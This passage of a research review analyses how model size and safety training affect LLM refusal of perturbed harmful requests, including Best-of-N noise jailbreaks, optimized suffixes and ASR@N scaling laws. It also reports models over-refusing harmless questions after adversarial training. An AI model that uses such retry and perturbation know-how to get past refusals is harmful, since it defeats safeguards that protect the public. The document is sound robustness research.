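*Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) comes closest to testing both factors across model sizes. It tested ten open models, including three sizes of Gemma 3, on 200 harmful requests in Arabic, Hindi and English. The models then received the same requests with the Arabic and Hindi written in Latin letters and some of the English letters replaced by digits. All three Gemma models refused at least 93% of the normally written requests in every language. The table shows how they responded to the altered ones. The column for answers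 comes from subtracting rounded figures, so it may be off by a point.

| Altered requests | Gemma 3 model | Refused | Answered | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1B | 56% | 0% | 44% |
| Arabic | 4B | 24% | 5% | 71% |
| Arabic | 27B | 74% | 14% | 12% |
| Hindi | 1B | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Hindi | 4B | 26% | 11% | 63% |
| Hindi | 27B | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| English | 1B | 46% | 0% | 54% |
| English | 4B | 32% | 1% | 67% |
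| English | 27B | 78% | 0% | 22% |

In all three languages, the refusal rate falls from the smallest model (1 billion parameters) to the middle one (4 billion) and then rises. Where the middle model failed to refuse, it mostly misunderstood the request and wrote about something else, so its lower refusal rate doesn't show that it is much less safe than the smallest model. The smallest model may not have understood much either, since a model can refuse a request because the text looks strange.

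The two-factor formula can be applied to the two larger models if any reply that answers or refuses counts as evidence that the model decoded the request. Both models complied with about one in six of the Arabic requests they decoded, but the larger of the two decoded three times as many, so it answered almost three times as many. The larger model also decoded more of the Hindi requests, but it complied with only about 9% of those it decoded, compared with about 30% for the smaller model, so it answered a slightly smaller share overall. The Arabic results therefore resemble the rising part of the invented example and the Hindi results the falling part, although the Hindi drop amounts to only about six requests.

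Bin Safi also tested two sizes each of Gemma 2 and Qwen3. In both families the larger model answered more of the altered Arabic and Hindi requests than the smaller one, as the view predicts. It also refused more of them, and refusals rose more than answers did. Across all ten models, better reading mostly came with more refusal. Those that coped better with harmless requests in Latin-letter Arabic also refused more of the harmful ones (a correlation of 0.96).

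Few of the answers were dangerous. A second judge looked for specific, usable harmful content and found it in at most 4.5% of any model's replies to one kind of altered request. The rate reached 5.0% for requests in normal writing. Gemma 3 27B had the highest rate on the altered Arabic requests, at 4.0%, and Bin Safi suggests that larger models might have even higher rates. Bin Safi limited most replies to 96 tokens, which could have cut off harmful content, but the rate still stayed at or below 4.0% when five of the models could write up to 256 tokens.

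The study also shows that decode ability is hard to measure. When Bin Safi asked Qwen3 4B to choose the meaning of an altered Arabic request from four similar options, it was right 78.5% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Given such requests as ordinary prompts, it answered or refused only about 6% of them. A model can evidently work out a request's meaning when asked to and still not use it when replying. Multiplying the decode rate from a separate test by a compliance rate could therefore greatly overstate the danger.

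To settle this, researchers would need to measure decoding and refusal together across many sizes of one model family and generation, using encodings of increasing difficulty. They would have to judge decoding from the models' replies and include harmless encoded requests as a check, because *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) found that models refused nearly everything in encodings they could not read. If models have to learn to refuse requests in each new encoding separately, the attack success rate for each encoding should peak at some model size, and harder encodings should shift that peak to larger models without lowering it. If models instead refuse based on what a request means, larger models should comply with a smaller share of the requests they decode, even in formats their safety training never covered, and harder encodings should produce lower peaks or none.

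## The view that safety training matters more than size

Models of different sizes often differ in their safety training too, so an apparent effect of size may come from that training. On this view, a model's size is mostly a proxy for the amount and quality of its safety training. A small model with thorough safety training should then refuse misspelled requests more consistently than a large model with poor safety training, and adding parameters without safety training should not reliably help.

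*HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark for jailbreaks and defenses against them, was an early source of this view. It found no correlation between size and robustness within six model families, whose models ranged from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Robustness differed greatly between families, which it attributed to training data and procedures. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) likewise found that refusal behavior varies less within families than between them, even across generations and sizes.

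But model families differ in more than safety training. Models in one family usually share an architecture, much of their initial training data and their developer's policy on what to refuse. A family's behavior can also change sharply between generations, as Llama's did. A cleaner test would vary size and safety training separately.

### Size without safety training

Howe and colleagues began with models that had no safety training. They used Pythia models from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion, and adapted each model to choose between two labels instead of writing text. The six tasks were to spot spam, tell positive film reviews from negative ones, pick the more helpful of two conversations, pick the more harmless of two conversations, check whether two passwords match, and pick the longer of two words. The Qwen2.5 models did only the first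 four.

The attacks added a short string of tokens to each text. Some strings were random, and others came from a search for tokens that would push the model toward the wrong label. Both kinds are surface perturbations because they leave the right answer unchanged, but an optimized string causes far more errors than ordinary typos. In these tasks, the ASR is the share of correctly labeled texts that the model gets wrong after the attack.

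Larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, attacks with optimized strings succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, the attack success rate was higher for the model with 6.7 billion parameters than for the one with 124 million. Size made no difference on word length. Larger Qwen2.5 models seemed somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam and not clearly on helpfulness.

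Even the smallest Pythia model labeled at least 98% of emails correctly before the attack, so lack of ability doesn't explain the spam result. Chance may explain part of it. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same project, tested copies of the same models saved at slightly different points near the end of their initial training. The choice of copy and the random seed sometimes mattered more than a tenfold difference in size. Most studies of refusals, including the size experiment by Vega and colleagues, test only one model of each size, so chance could create or hide a trend in their results.

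*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in reward models, which score other models' answers. It tested three models of different sizes from one family, none known to have had adversarial training. The model with 3 billion parameters was generally harder to fool than those with 1 and 8 billion, and one attack, which inserts sentences into the text, worked better as size increased.

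### Adversarial training at different sizes

Adversarial training is safety training on inputs built to make the model fail. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked some of the training texts and added 200 attacked texts to a growing pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 correctly labeled texts drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Increasing model size alone had not lowered the rate as reliably.

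Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer attacked texts, to reach a given attack success rate, but they needed more computation overall because each round takes more computation on a larger model. For example, if a small model needs ten rounds and a model ten times its size needs four, the large model needs 60% fewer attacked texts but four times the computation. A developer who is short of good examples would therefore do better with the large model, while one who is short of computation would do better to train the small model for longer.

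Attackers can spend more computation too. For each model size, Howe and colleagues compared the computation spent on adversarial training with the computation an attacker would need to succeed 2% of the time. On logarithmic scales the relation is roughly a straight line with slope s, so that

attack computation = c × (training computation)^s

If the developer doubles the computation used for training, the attacker has to multiply the computation used for the attack by 2^s, where s is the slope, to keep the same success rate. At a slope of 1, the attacker would also have to double its computation. Every slope in the study was below 1. At a slope of 0.5, for example, the attacker would need only about 1.4 times as much. For a model of fixed size, the attack therefore succeeds more often if both sides double their computation.

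However, larger models had higher lines (a larger c), so after the same amount of training they took more effort to attack. If that continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would eventually take more effort than defending it. This is the study's best argument for scale, but it assumes that a trend in small classifiers continues in much larger models. It also concerns attackers who search for an optimized string, not random typos, which require no search.

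The study also tested whether protection carries over to attacks that the training did not cover. After training on strings at the end of the text, larger models kept most of their protection when the string came shortly before the end, while smaller models kept less. No model was reliably protected against strings at the beginning, which fits Wei and colleagues' argument that safety training may not extend to unfamiliar formats.

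It is unclear how model size affects the benefit of training on random strings, the kind of training closest to training on noise. In 2024, Howe and colleagues reported that it protected only the larger models against optimized strings. But the later, larger study found that the smallest models benefited most, with their attack success rate falling from above 95% to below 75%.

### Why refusals improved with size

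Of the models in the study, only the chat versions of Qwen2.5 had safety training at the start. Howe and colleagues tested them on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful questions, by adding optimized strings to the questions that each model had refused without them. The attack success rate fell with every increase in model size.

Howe and colleagues credit safety training for this steady trend, which resembles the one they saw in classifiers after adversarial training. They reason that larger models learned more from the safety examples in their training. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because the models with safety training were also given a different task. Qwen2.5 models without safety training would not have made a good comparison, since they would have refused few requests to begin with.

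The result is also harder to interpret because the smallest model refused only 55.6% of plain questions. Only the models with 3 billion parameters or more refused over 90%. Scoring the smallest model on its easier cases should have made it look more robust than it was, so the real advantage of size may be larger than reported. But the low refusal rate also shows that the smallest model either learned much less from its safety training, which would be an effect of size, or received less effective training.

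### Safety training against random noise

Vega and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they measured the effects of size and of additional safety training on refusals under the same kinds of noise. One method, circuit breaking, trains a model so that its internal processing breaks down when it begins to produce harmful content. It lowered Mistral 7B's ASR under noise by an average of 55.9 percentage points. In their main example of a size effect, going from 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters in Qwen 2 lowered it by 23.2 points. Of the factors they studied, they rank additional safety training first and size second, ahead of compression and of randomness in how the model chooses its words.

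The ranking compares striking examples, though, and Mistral had plenty of room to improve because it had no explicit safety training. Llama 3 8B, which already had such training, gained much less from the same method. Both figures also measure the level of failure rather than sensitivity to surface changes. Mistral's sensitivity could have changed little if it just refused more requests of every kind.

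Vega and colleagues also tested a version of Zephyr 7B that had gone through adversarial training on optimized strings of 20 tokens. It also became safer under random noise, which it had not seen in training. But when they added random strings of 5 to 50 characters to harmful requests, the protection weakened as the strings got shorter.

They suspected that the model had learned to refuse anything that ended in a long meaningless string, so they added random strings to 80 harmless prompts. Refusals rose with string length up to about 25 characters, roughly the length used in training, and then leveled off. Many of the refusals repeated the exact sentence the model had learned in adversarial training. Some of its apparent robustness was therefore a reaction to the noise, and testing only harmful requests would have made this look like an improvement.

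The model also refused some harmless questions that had no noise. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) tested it on 5,700 exam questions, and it refused 308, while the original Zephyr refused none. A Zephyr model trained with one of that paper's own methods refused 217. Safety training can have a large effect on refusals under noise, but a lower ASR alone doesn't show that the model recognizes harm better.

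### Training a model to ignore the wording

Consistency training deals with wording more directly, by teaching a model to respond to a changed request as it already responds to the plain one. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, recorded each model's reply to a plain harmful request and then trained the model to give the same reply when jailbreak text surrounded the request. They used only requests that the model refused in plain form but answered when the jailbreak text was added, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model.

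The experiment included two sizes from each of two Gemma generations, so both size and training varied. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on two sets of harmful requests with jailbreak text, ClearHarm and WildGuardTest, before and after consistency training.

| Model | ClearHarm, before | ClearHarm, after | WildGuardTest, before | WildGuardTest, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4% | 2.1% | 39.2% | 16.8% |
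| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3% | 3.5% | 44.4% | 17.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8% | 33.7% | 51.4% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 11.0% | 55.5% | 18.4% |

Before the training, the larger model was safer in only one of the four comparisons. The training then lowered every model's ASR by far more than the difference between the two sizes in either generation. This is some of the clearest evidence for jailbreak text that training matters more than size.

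The training reduced the ASR of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on ClearHarm from 67.8% to 2.9%, but it also reduced the model's rate of answering harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks from 98.1% to 73.1%. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples to the training would reduce this problem. They also tried training the model's internal activity, instead of its replies, to stay the same. This mostly preserved helpfulness but left Gemini's ASR on ClearHarm at 52.2%.

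A model that practices on fixed replies may memorize their wording and fail on unfamiliar jailbreaks. To avoid this, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, had the model write its own reply to the changed request at every step. A frozen copy of the original model, which saw only the plain request, then scored each token of that reply. The training reduces the following difference, averaged over the reply:

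difference = ln P(token | changed request, trained model) − ln P(token | plain request, original model)

Both probabilities also depend on the reply so far. Suppose the model being trained has a 60% chance of opening its reply to a jailbreak with "Sure", while the original model has a 1% chance of opening its reply to the plain request that way. The difference in log probability is ln(0.60/0.01), or about 4.1, and training makes "Sure" less likely.

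Han and colleagues compared on-policy training with training on fixed replies in Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. On a fixed set of jailbreaks, the original models had attack success rates (ASRs) of 32% to 38%, and both methods cut these to 4% or less. When an attacking model learned to target each model separately, the average ASR was 97% for the original models, 5% after training on fixed replies and close to zero after on-policy training. (These figures come from the paper's results section, but its abstract implies 13% for training on fixed replies.) Training on fixed replies also reduced gpt-oss-20b's accuracy to single digits on three tests of general ability, while on-policy training preserved much more of it.

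Consistency is only useful if the model already refuses the plain request. A model that answers harmful requests however they are written is also consistent, and training it on those answers would entrench the problem. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied seven consistency methods to models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. The methods generally reduced some kinds of misbehavior, such as exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, but increased sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong.

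Identical replies are also a stricter goal than safety requires. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found that training on fixed replies taught models to stop mentioning a misleading hint even when they still followed it. Their alternative only trains a model to show a given behavior equally often with and without the hint. For refusals, the goal would be the same refusal rate for plain and misspelled requests, or a sensitivity of zero. They tested the method only on sycophancy.

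These experiments changed requests with role-play, hints and other added text, so they don't show how well consistency training works against typos. Protection sometimes carries over from one problem to another. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that training on jailbreaks also reduced sycophancy. But when the researchers trained a model's internal activity to stay stable under repeated rejection by a user, the model became less stable and refused fewer harmful requests. A developer who wants a model to refuse consistently despite typos would probably need to train on typos and test for them separately.

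### How size and training work together

Those who credit scale can reply that larger models learn more from each safety example, so size and training are not competing explanations. Howe and colleagues wrote in 2024 that larger models have a "profound" advantage when the supply of attacked examples is the limiting factor, as when people have to write them by hand. Their larger models also leveled off at a lower attack success rate after many rounds of adversarial training, though the smaller ones might have caught up if trained with as much computation.

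*Decoding-Level Taboo* (2026) found a similar interaction between size and training outside safety. It disrupted Qwen2.5 models' choice of words while they solved school maths problems. At 0.5 billion parameters, the base model and the version further trained as an assistant each still solved 6% of the problems they could normally solve. At 32 billion, the base model still solved 59% and the trained version 93%. On factual questions, though, the trained versions had only a small advantage at every size. Refusing a request also may not resemble multi-step maths.

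The Gemma results give this reply some support on refusals. On ClearHarm, the log-odds of a harmful answer fell by 4.2 for the larger Gemma 2 model and 4.0 for the smaller one, and by 3.3 for the larger Gemma 3 model and 2.7 for the smaller one. The larger model again improved more in both generations on WildGuardTest. The Gemma 2 differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. The Gemma 3 gap may not be due to size alone, because Irpan and colleagues picked the best of several training runs for each model and the number of training examples varied.

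The evidence from adversarial training is less favorable to the reply. In their later study, Howe and colleagues found that models of different sizes improved at similar rates, with larger models keeping any initial advantage but not extending it. A larger model may therefore need fewer examples mainly because it starts closer to the target. If so, the same safety training would preserve the gap between two models but not widen it.

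How much size matters may also depend on the quality of the training. Against the attacker that adapted to each model, Qwen3 4B had an ASR of about 12% after training on fixed replies, and Qwen3 8B had about 4%. After on-policy training, the rates were 0% and 1%, too low for size to make almost any difference. The comparison is imperfect because only the 8B model reasoned step by step before it answered.

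## How success grows when a perturbed request is repeated

Most of the results so far come from a single attempt at each request, and the noise experiment by Vega and colleagues stopped at 25 attempts. A user with a simple program can try thousands of times and needs only one harmful answer. ASR@N measures that risk as the share of harmful requests that a model answers at least once in N attempts, and it can be high even for a model that nearly always refuses.

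Repeating a harmful request can make a harmful answer more likely even when the wording stays the same. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) tested a model with 50 unaltered harmful requests, each sent 100 times, with ordinary randomness in the replies. When researchers checked the replies by hand, about 42% of the requests had drawn at least one harmful answer. Automated judges gave sharply different figures for the same replies.

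The effect of more attempts on ASR@N depends on how the per-prompt success rate, the chance that one attempt at a given request succeeds, varies across requests. The 42% alone does not show this variation. If every request had the same rate, it would be about 0.5%, and 1,000 attempts would succeed on 99.6% of the requests. If 42% of the requests were easy and the model never answered the rest, 1,000 attempts would still succeed on only 42%.

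A single-attempt test averages over that variation. Chouldechova and colleagues sent a model 100 harmful requests at different temperatures, which control how randomly a model chooses its words. The average single-attempt success rate stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the per-prompt rates became much more spread out. At a higher temperature, the same single-attempt ASR can therefore come with a much higher ASR@N. The researchers add that anyone can raise the reported success of any jailbreak by sampling more replies, so two ASRs are comparable only if they are based on the same number of attempts.

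### Up to 10,000 noisy copies

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured the combined effect of repetition and light noise. They sent each model up to 10,000 copies of each of 159 HarmBench requests, with random typos and capitals, and stopped when a judge flagged a harmful answer. All eight models in the text experiment eventually answered about half of the requests or more. The attack success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 0.6% with one plain attempt and 78% with up to 10,000 noisy ones.

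The judge's false alarms are already a problem at 25 attempts and matter even more here. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand, a model that never gives a harmful answer would have an ASR@1,000 of 63%. Hughes and colleagues therefore checked every flagged reply by hand. They counted a reply as harmful if it gave information relevant to the request, even if the information was incomplete.

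A false alarm ended the run for a request, so when the hand check caught one, the request counted as a failure even though a later attempt might have succeeded. Some of the curves level off at high N for this reason, and Hughes and colleagues warn that the plateau does not show a real limit.

They found that a simple formula fits most of the curves:

−log(ASR@N) = a N^(−b)

The constant a sets the starting level, since ASR is e^(−a) at one attempt. The exponent b sets how fast ASR rises with more attempts. With the invented values a = 3 and b = 0.3, ASR@N is 5% at one attempt, 22% at 10, 47% at 100, 69% at 1,000 and 83% at 10,000. The formula is a power law, so each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies −log(ASR) by the same factor, here about a half.

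Hughes and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to the first 1,000 attempts and forecasting the ASR at 10,000. For text, the forecasts were off by 4.4 percentage points on average. They were too low for models whose final ASR was high.

How Hughes and colleagues built the curves may explain part of that shortfall. They ran each request once, stopping at the first success, then shuffled the recorded outcomes to simulate other runs. Because the success came last in the real run, shuffling can move it earlier but never later. This makes ASR@N too high at small N and the fitted slope too shallow. They tried modifying the resampling to correct the low forecasts.

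### What noise adds to repetition

To separate the effect of noise from that of repetition, Hughes and colleagues also sent the same 159 requests 500 times each without noise. On the three models they highlight, the ASR after 500 noisy attempts was 3.5 to 22 times the ASR after 500 plain ones. The noisy curves were also steeper, so the benefit of noise grew with the number of attempts.

Only the difference in success rate between repeating a perturbed request and repeating the original measures sensitivity to surface changes. If perturbation makes success grow faster, this difference should still be modest after 25 attempts, as it was when Vega and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B.

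Noise helps by varying the model's input. At a temperature of zero, repeating a plain request barely raised the ASR. Noisy copies still worked well at that temperature, though the final ASR on text was 0.7 to 27.7 points lower than at a temperature of 1, depending on the model.

Luck played a large part in most successes. When Hughes and colleagues sent each successful copy again 100 times at a temperature of 1, only about 30% of the answers were harmful. They found no clear relation between the kind of noise and the content of the request. When they gave the models lists of successful and failed copies, the models identified no difference between the lists.

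However, some requests were consistently harder than others. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by how many attempts each took and compared the rankings between models. The rank correlations were mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, so a request that took many attempts on one model usually took many on another. A version of Llama 3 8B trained with circuit breaking was an exception, with correlations of 0.3 to 0.5. These differences in difficulty give the average curve its shape.

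### From one request to a whole test set

Let p be the chance that a single attempt at a request succeeds. If attempts are independent, the chance that the model refuses all N of them is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially as N grows. If p is 1%, this chance is 37% for 100 attempts and 0.004% for 1,000. If p is 0.01%, it is 99% for 100 attempts and 90% for 1,000.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed the data from Hughes and colleagues and found this exponential pattern on each individual request. But the average over all requests followed a power law, which falls far more slowly, because the model answers the easy requests early and the hard ones remain. After N attempts, most of the requests that the model has never answered have a success rate below roughly 1/N. The average curve at large N therefore depends on how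 many requests have a success rate close to zero.

The calculation is short. Let f(p) be the distribution of success rates over the requests, and suppose that near zero it behaves like C p^(b−1), where C is a constant. For small p, (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−Np), so for large N

1 − ASR@N = ∫ (1 − p)^N f(p) dp ≈ ∫ e^(−Np) C p^(b−1) dp = C Γ(b) N^(−b)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. When ASR@N is close to 1, 1 − ASR@N almost equals −log(ASR@N), so the result matches the formula that Hughes and colleagues fitted. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions. If the average follows a power law at large N, the success rates must have this shape near zero.

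The same reasoning explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception, with an ASR that rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the model answered every request within the permitted attempts. It had no group of nearly impossible requests to slow the rise in its average ASR.

The mathematics doesn't guarantee that success rates will have this shape. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers choose problems of varied difficulty, and that researchers take more interest in striking patterns such as power laws. If they are right, the exponent depends on the choice of requests as well as on the model. A test set with many borderline requests would give a larger b than one of requests that nearly every model refuses.

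The derivation also assumes that every attempt at a request has the same chance of success, whatever happened on earlier attempts. This is reasonable for random noise, but not for a person who learns from each refusal and rewrites the request.

### A formula with two parameters

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the success rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, α and β, and its average, α/(α + β), is the ASR at one attempt. The share of requests that the model refuses every time is then approximately

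1 − ASR@N ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] N^(−α)

The exponent b in the earlier fit is now α. A small α means that many requests have success rates near zero, so the ASR grows slowly. A larger α means faster growth. (One passage in the paper states the reverse, which contradicts its formula.)

Because of the two parameters, one model can look safer than another at some numbers of attempts and less safe at others. In an invented example, model A has α = 0.4 and β = 4, and model B has α = 0.2 and β = 1.

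| Invented example | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, 1 attempt | 9% | 17% |
| ASR@10 | 41% | 43% |
| ASR@100 | 74% | 63% |
| ASR@1,000 | 89% | 77% |
| ASR@10,000 | 96% | 85% |

Model A looks almost twice as safe as model B on a single attempt, but by about the fourteenth attempt it is less safe, and the gap keeps growing up to 100 attempts. Success rates vary more across model B's requests. About 13% of them succeed more than half the time, against 2% for model A, which explains B's worse start. But 25% of B's requests have a success rate below one in a thousand, against 12% for A. After many attempts, halving the share of requests that have never succeeded takes 5.7 times as many attempts for model A and 32 times as many for model B.

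Feng and colleagues found that, on one model, random character noise had a lower attack success rate than a specially trained attack after one attempt but a higher one after fifteen. The ranking of two models can also reverse with more attempts, so a test with one attempt per request cannot show which model is safer against a persistent user.

A forecast from a small test must account for requests that have not succeeded yet. If a request fails 100 times, a researcher who uses its observed success rate of zero will predict that it never succeeds. Feng and colleagues instead estimate α from the successes and failures on all requests. To predict the share of requests still without a success after N attempts, they multiply the share after n attempts by (n/N)^α. With α at 0.4, ten times as many attempts reduce that share to 40% of its earlier value.

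They tested the method on HarmBench with three kinds of attack, two models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, it predicted the ASR at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 points, compared with 12.0 points when using the observed rates without adjustment. For character noise alone, the method's errors ranged from 0.9 to 6 points. With 80 requests instead of 159, its average error rose only to 2.1 points.

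Switching judges changed the measured ASR by more than the forecasting error. With the same noise on Llama 3.1 8B, the measured ASR at 1,000 attempts was 97.6% with one judge and 88.0% with the other. Feng and colleagues therefore treat α and β as joint properties of the attack, the model, the judge and the set of requests.

### Whether the exponent is constant

Two later papers dispute, for different reasons, that the exponent b is constant. If it were, researchers could estimate it from a small test and use it to compare models at any number of attempts.

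Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that a strong enough attack changes the form of the curve. They consider the lowest success rate that any request approaches, written here as p_min. If p_min is zero, some requests are almost perfectly safe and the power law holds. If it is above zero, even the hardest requests give way at a steady rate, and an exponential factor appears:

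1 − ASR@N ≈ C N^(−ν) e^(−μN), with e^(−μ) = 1 − p_min

The exponent ν has the same role as b. If p_min is 1%, the exponential factor is 0.37 at 100 attempts and about 0.00004 at 1,000. The curve therefore looks much like a power law at first and then drops steeply, a change that Halder and colleagues call a crossover.

*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* reports that success grew slowly, following a power law, when the researchers repeated plain requests. When they added text designed to defeat the refusal, growth became closer to exponential for the weaker models but stayed close to a power law for a stronger OpenAI model. The abstract reports broadly consistent behavior in models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, with several attack methods and two sets of requests. The researchers also built a simplified theory of text generation, borrowed from the physics of disordered magnets,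 in which a weak push toward harmful answers gives power-law growth and a strong push gives exponential growth.

Their argument explains why the curve should depend on the balance between an attack and a model's safety training. It also fits the earlier noise data for Llama 3 8B, where no requests were nearly impossible and success rose faster than a power law. However, the experiments used text written to defeat refusals, which is a much stronger intervention than typos, so they do not show that light noise usually produces a crossover.

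In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) argues that the exponent keeps rising slowly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of N. He rejects both a constant exponent and a crossover caused by the model. He assumes that each request has a barrier E and a success rate of e^(−E), and that the barriers are normally distributed across requests. This leaves fewer requests with success rates extremely close to zero than the Beta distribution does, which is why the exponent keeps rising.

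The exponent at a given N is the slope of the curve at that point on logarithmic scales. With the values Biroli fitted to Qwen2.5 7B, his formula gives an exponent of about 0.5 at 100 attempts, 1.0 at 1,000 and 1.5 at 10,000. In his measurements on the 3B version, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, without leveling off.

The exponent's rise at small numbers of attempts is weak evidence against Feng and colleagues, because their law also predicts it. Under that law, the exponent for model A in the invented example is about 0.09 at one attempt, 0.29 at 10 and 0.39 at 100, close to its final value of 0.4. The two accounts differ over whether the exponent stops rising.

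Forecasts are a better test of this. Biroli fitted both laws to data with up to 100 noisy versions of each request, then predicted the share of requests that would still be unbroken after up to 10,000 versions. On the two Qwen models, his own law's predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, and the Beta law's by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9. His law also did better on requests left out of the fit. Feng and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since three of their four forecasts for character noise were too low, as one would expect if the exponent keeps rising.

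The two laws can differ very little in practice. On the smaller Qwen model, they were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. Beyond that, fewer than one in a thousand requests remained unbroken, so both laws would give an ASR above 99.9%. On the larger model, the laws diverged within a few hundred attempts, when more requests were still unbroken.

### Why a small test set can look exponential

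Biroli offers another explanation for the crossover. A real test set has a limited number of requests, so after enough attempts only the hardest one keeps the ASR below 100%. As with any single request, the chance that the model still hasn't answered it shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The curve must therefore become exponential eventually, even if a larger set of requests would follow a different law for much longer.

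He checked this by drawing smaller sets at random from his 400 requests. The curve turned exponential later for larger sets. If a minimum success rate built into the model caused the turn, it should come at about the same number of attempts for all reasonably large sets. With one of his judges, the smaller Qwen model gave at least 90 supposedly harmful answers to every request in 10,000 attempts. The hardest request therefore had a success rate of about 1%, and it began to dominate the curve after roughly 100 attempts.

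That early turn also limits the evidence for a rising exponent. On this model, the steepest part of the measured rise overlaps with the range where the hardest request dominates, so it is hard to tell from the data whether the exponent would have leveled off. The range is longer with a stricter judge, and Biroli found that the exponent kept rising there too.

The accuracy of the judges is a larger concern. When people audited a sample of replies from the smaller Qwen model without seeing the judges' verdicts, they agreed with only 14% of the harmful labels from Biroli's main judge and 79% of those from the stricter one. A judge that flags harmless replies at random gives every request a minimum apparent success rate, which can make the curve exponential. Biroli repeated the forecasts with the stricter judge and with labels that both judges agreed on, and his law still did better than the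 Beta law. This supports his claim about the form of the curve, but most of the successes behind his main figures were not harmful answers.

His experiments also differ from the ones he criticizes. He mostly added noise to the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model, instead of changing letters. He tested character noise on only one model, with up to 100 noisy copies of each request. There, his law matched the measured attack success rates with an average error of 1.7 points. The runs with 10,000 copies used the internal noise. All five models had between 3 and 9 billion parameters.

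Biroli did not rerun the experiments by Halder and colleagues, and his theory does not cover the kind of attack they used, which searches step by step for effective text. Under both explanations, a stronger attack makes an exponential curve easier to see. Halder and colleagues attribute this to the attack raising the minimum success rate above zero, while Biroli attributes it to the attack raising the success rate of the hardest request in the set, so that this request determines the curve's shape after fewer attempts. Repeating the stronger attacks on much larger sets of requests would test which explanation is right, because the turn would move to larger N only if the size of the set caused it.

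For light noise, the exponent appears to change with N, although assuming a constant one gives useful forecasts from 100 attempts to 1,000. The exponent also depends on the strength of the noise. When Biroli increased the noise on the smaller Qwen model from the weakest level to the one in his main experiment, the spread of the barriers fell to about a third, which makes the exponent rise faster in his formula. A difference in exponent between two models is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers used the same requests, noise, judge and range of N for both.

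## Whether the growth curve depends on model size

If larger models resist repeated noise better, then in the formula −log(ASR@N) = a N^(−b) they should have a larger a (a lower attack success rate on the first attempt), a smaller b (slower growth), or both.

The table combines the coefficients Schaeffer and colleagues fitted to six commercial models with the success rates Hughes and colleagues measured on 159 requests. All six models date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them.

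| Model | a | b | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 | ASR@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.64 | 0.492 | 64% | 85% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 3.64 | 0.395 | 49% | 74% | 89% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6.16 | 0.303 | 18% | 42% | 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.30 | 0.256 | 11% | 30% | 50% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.63 | 0.448 | 66% | 85% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.44 | 0.312 | 41% | 63% | 78% |

(The published list of coefficients has "Claude 3.5 Opus", but the experiment used Claude 3 Opus.)

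With these coefficients, the formula gives rates 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the measured ones at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts. One possible reason is that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the formula to the judge's verdicts before people had corrected them. Slopes calculated directly from the measured rates between 100 and 10,000 attempts are slightly lower than the fitted slopes, but the same model in each developer's pair has the steeper slope.

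### Three pairs of models

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not disclose the sizes of these models. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash were the cheaper versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so they were presumably smaller.

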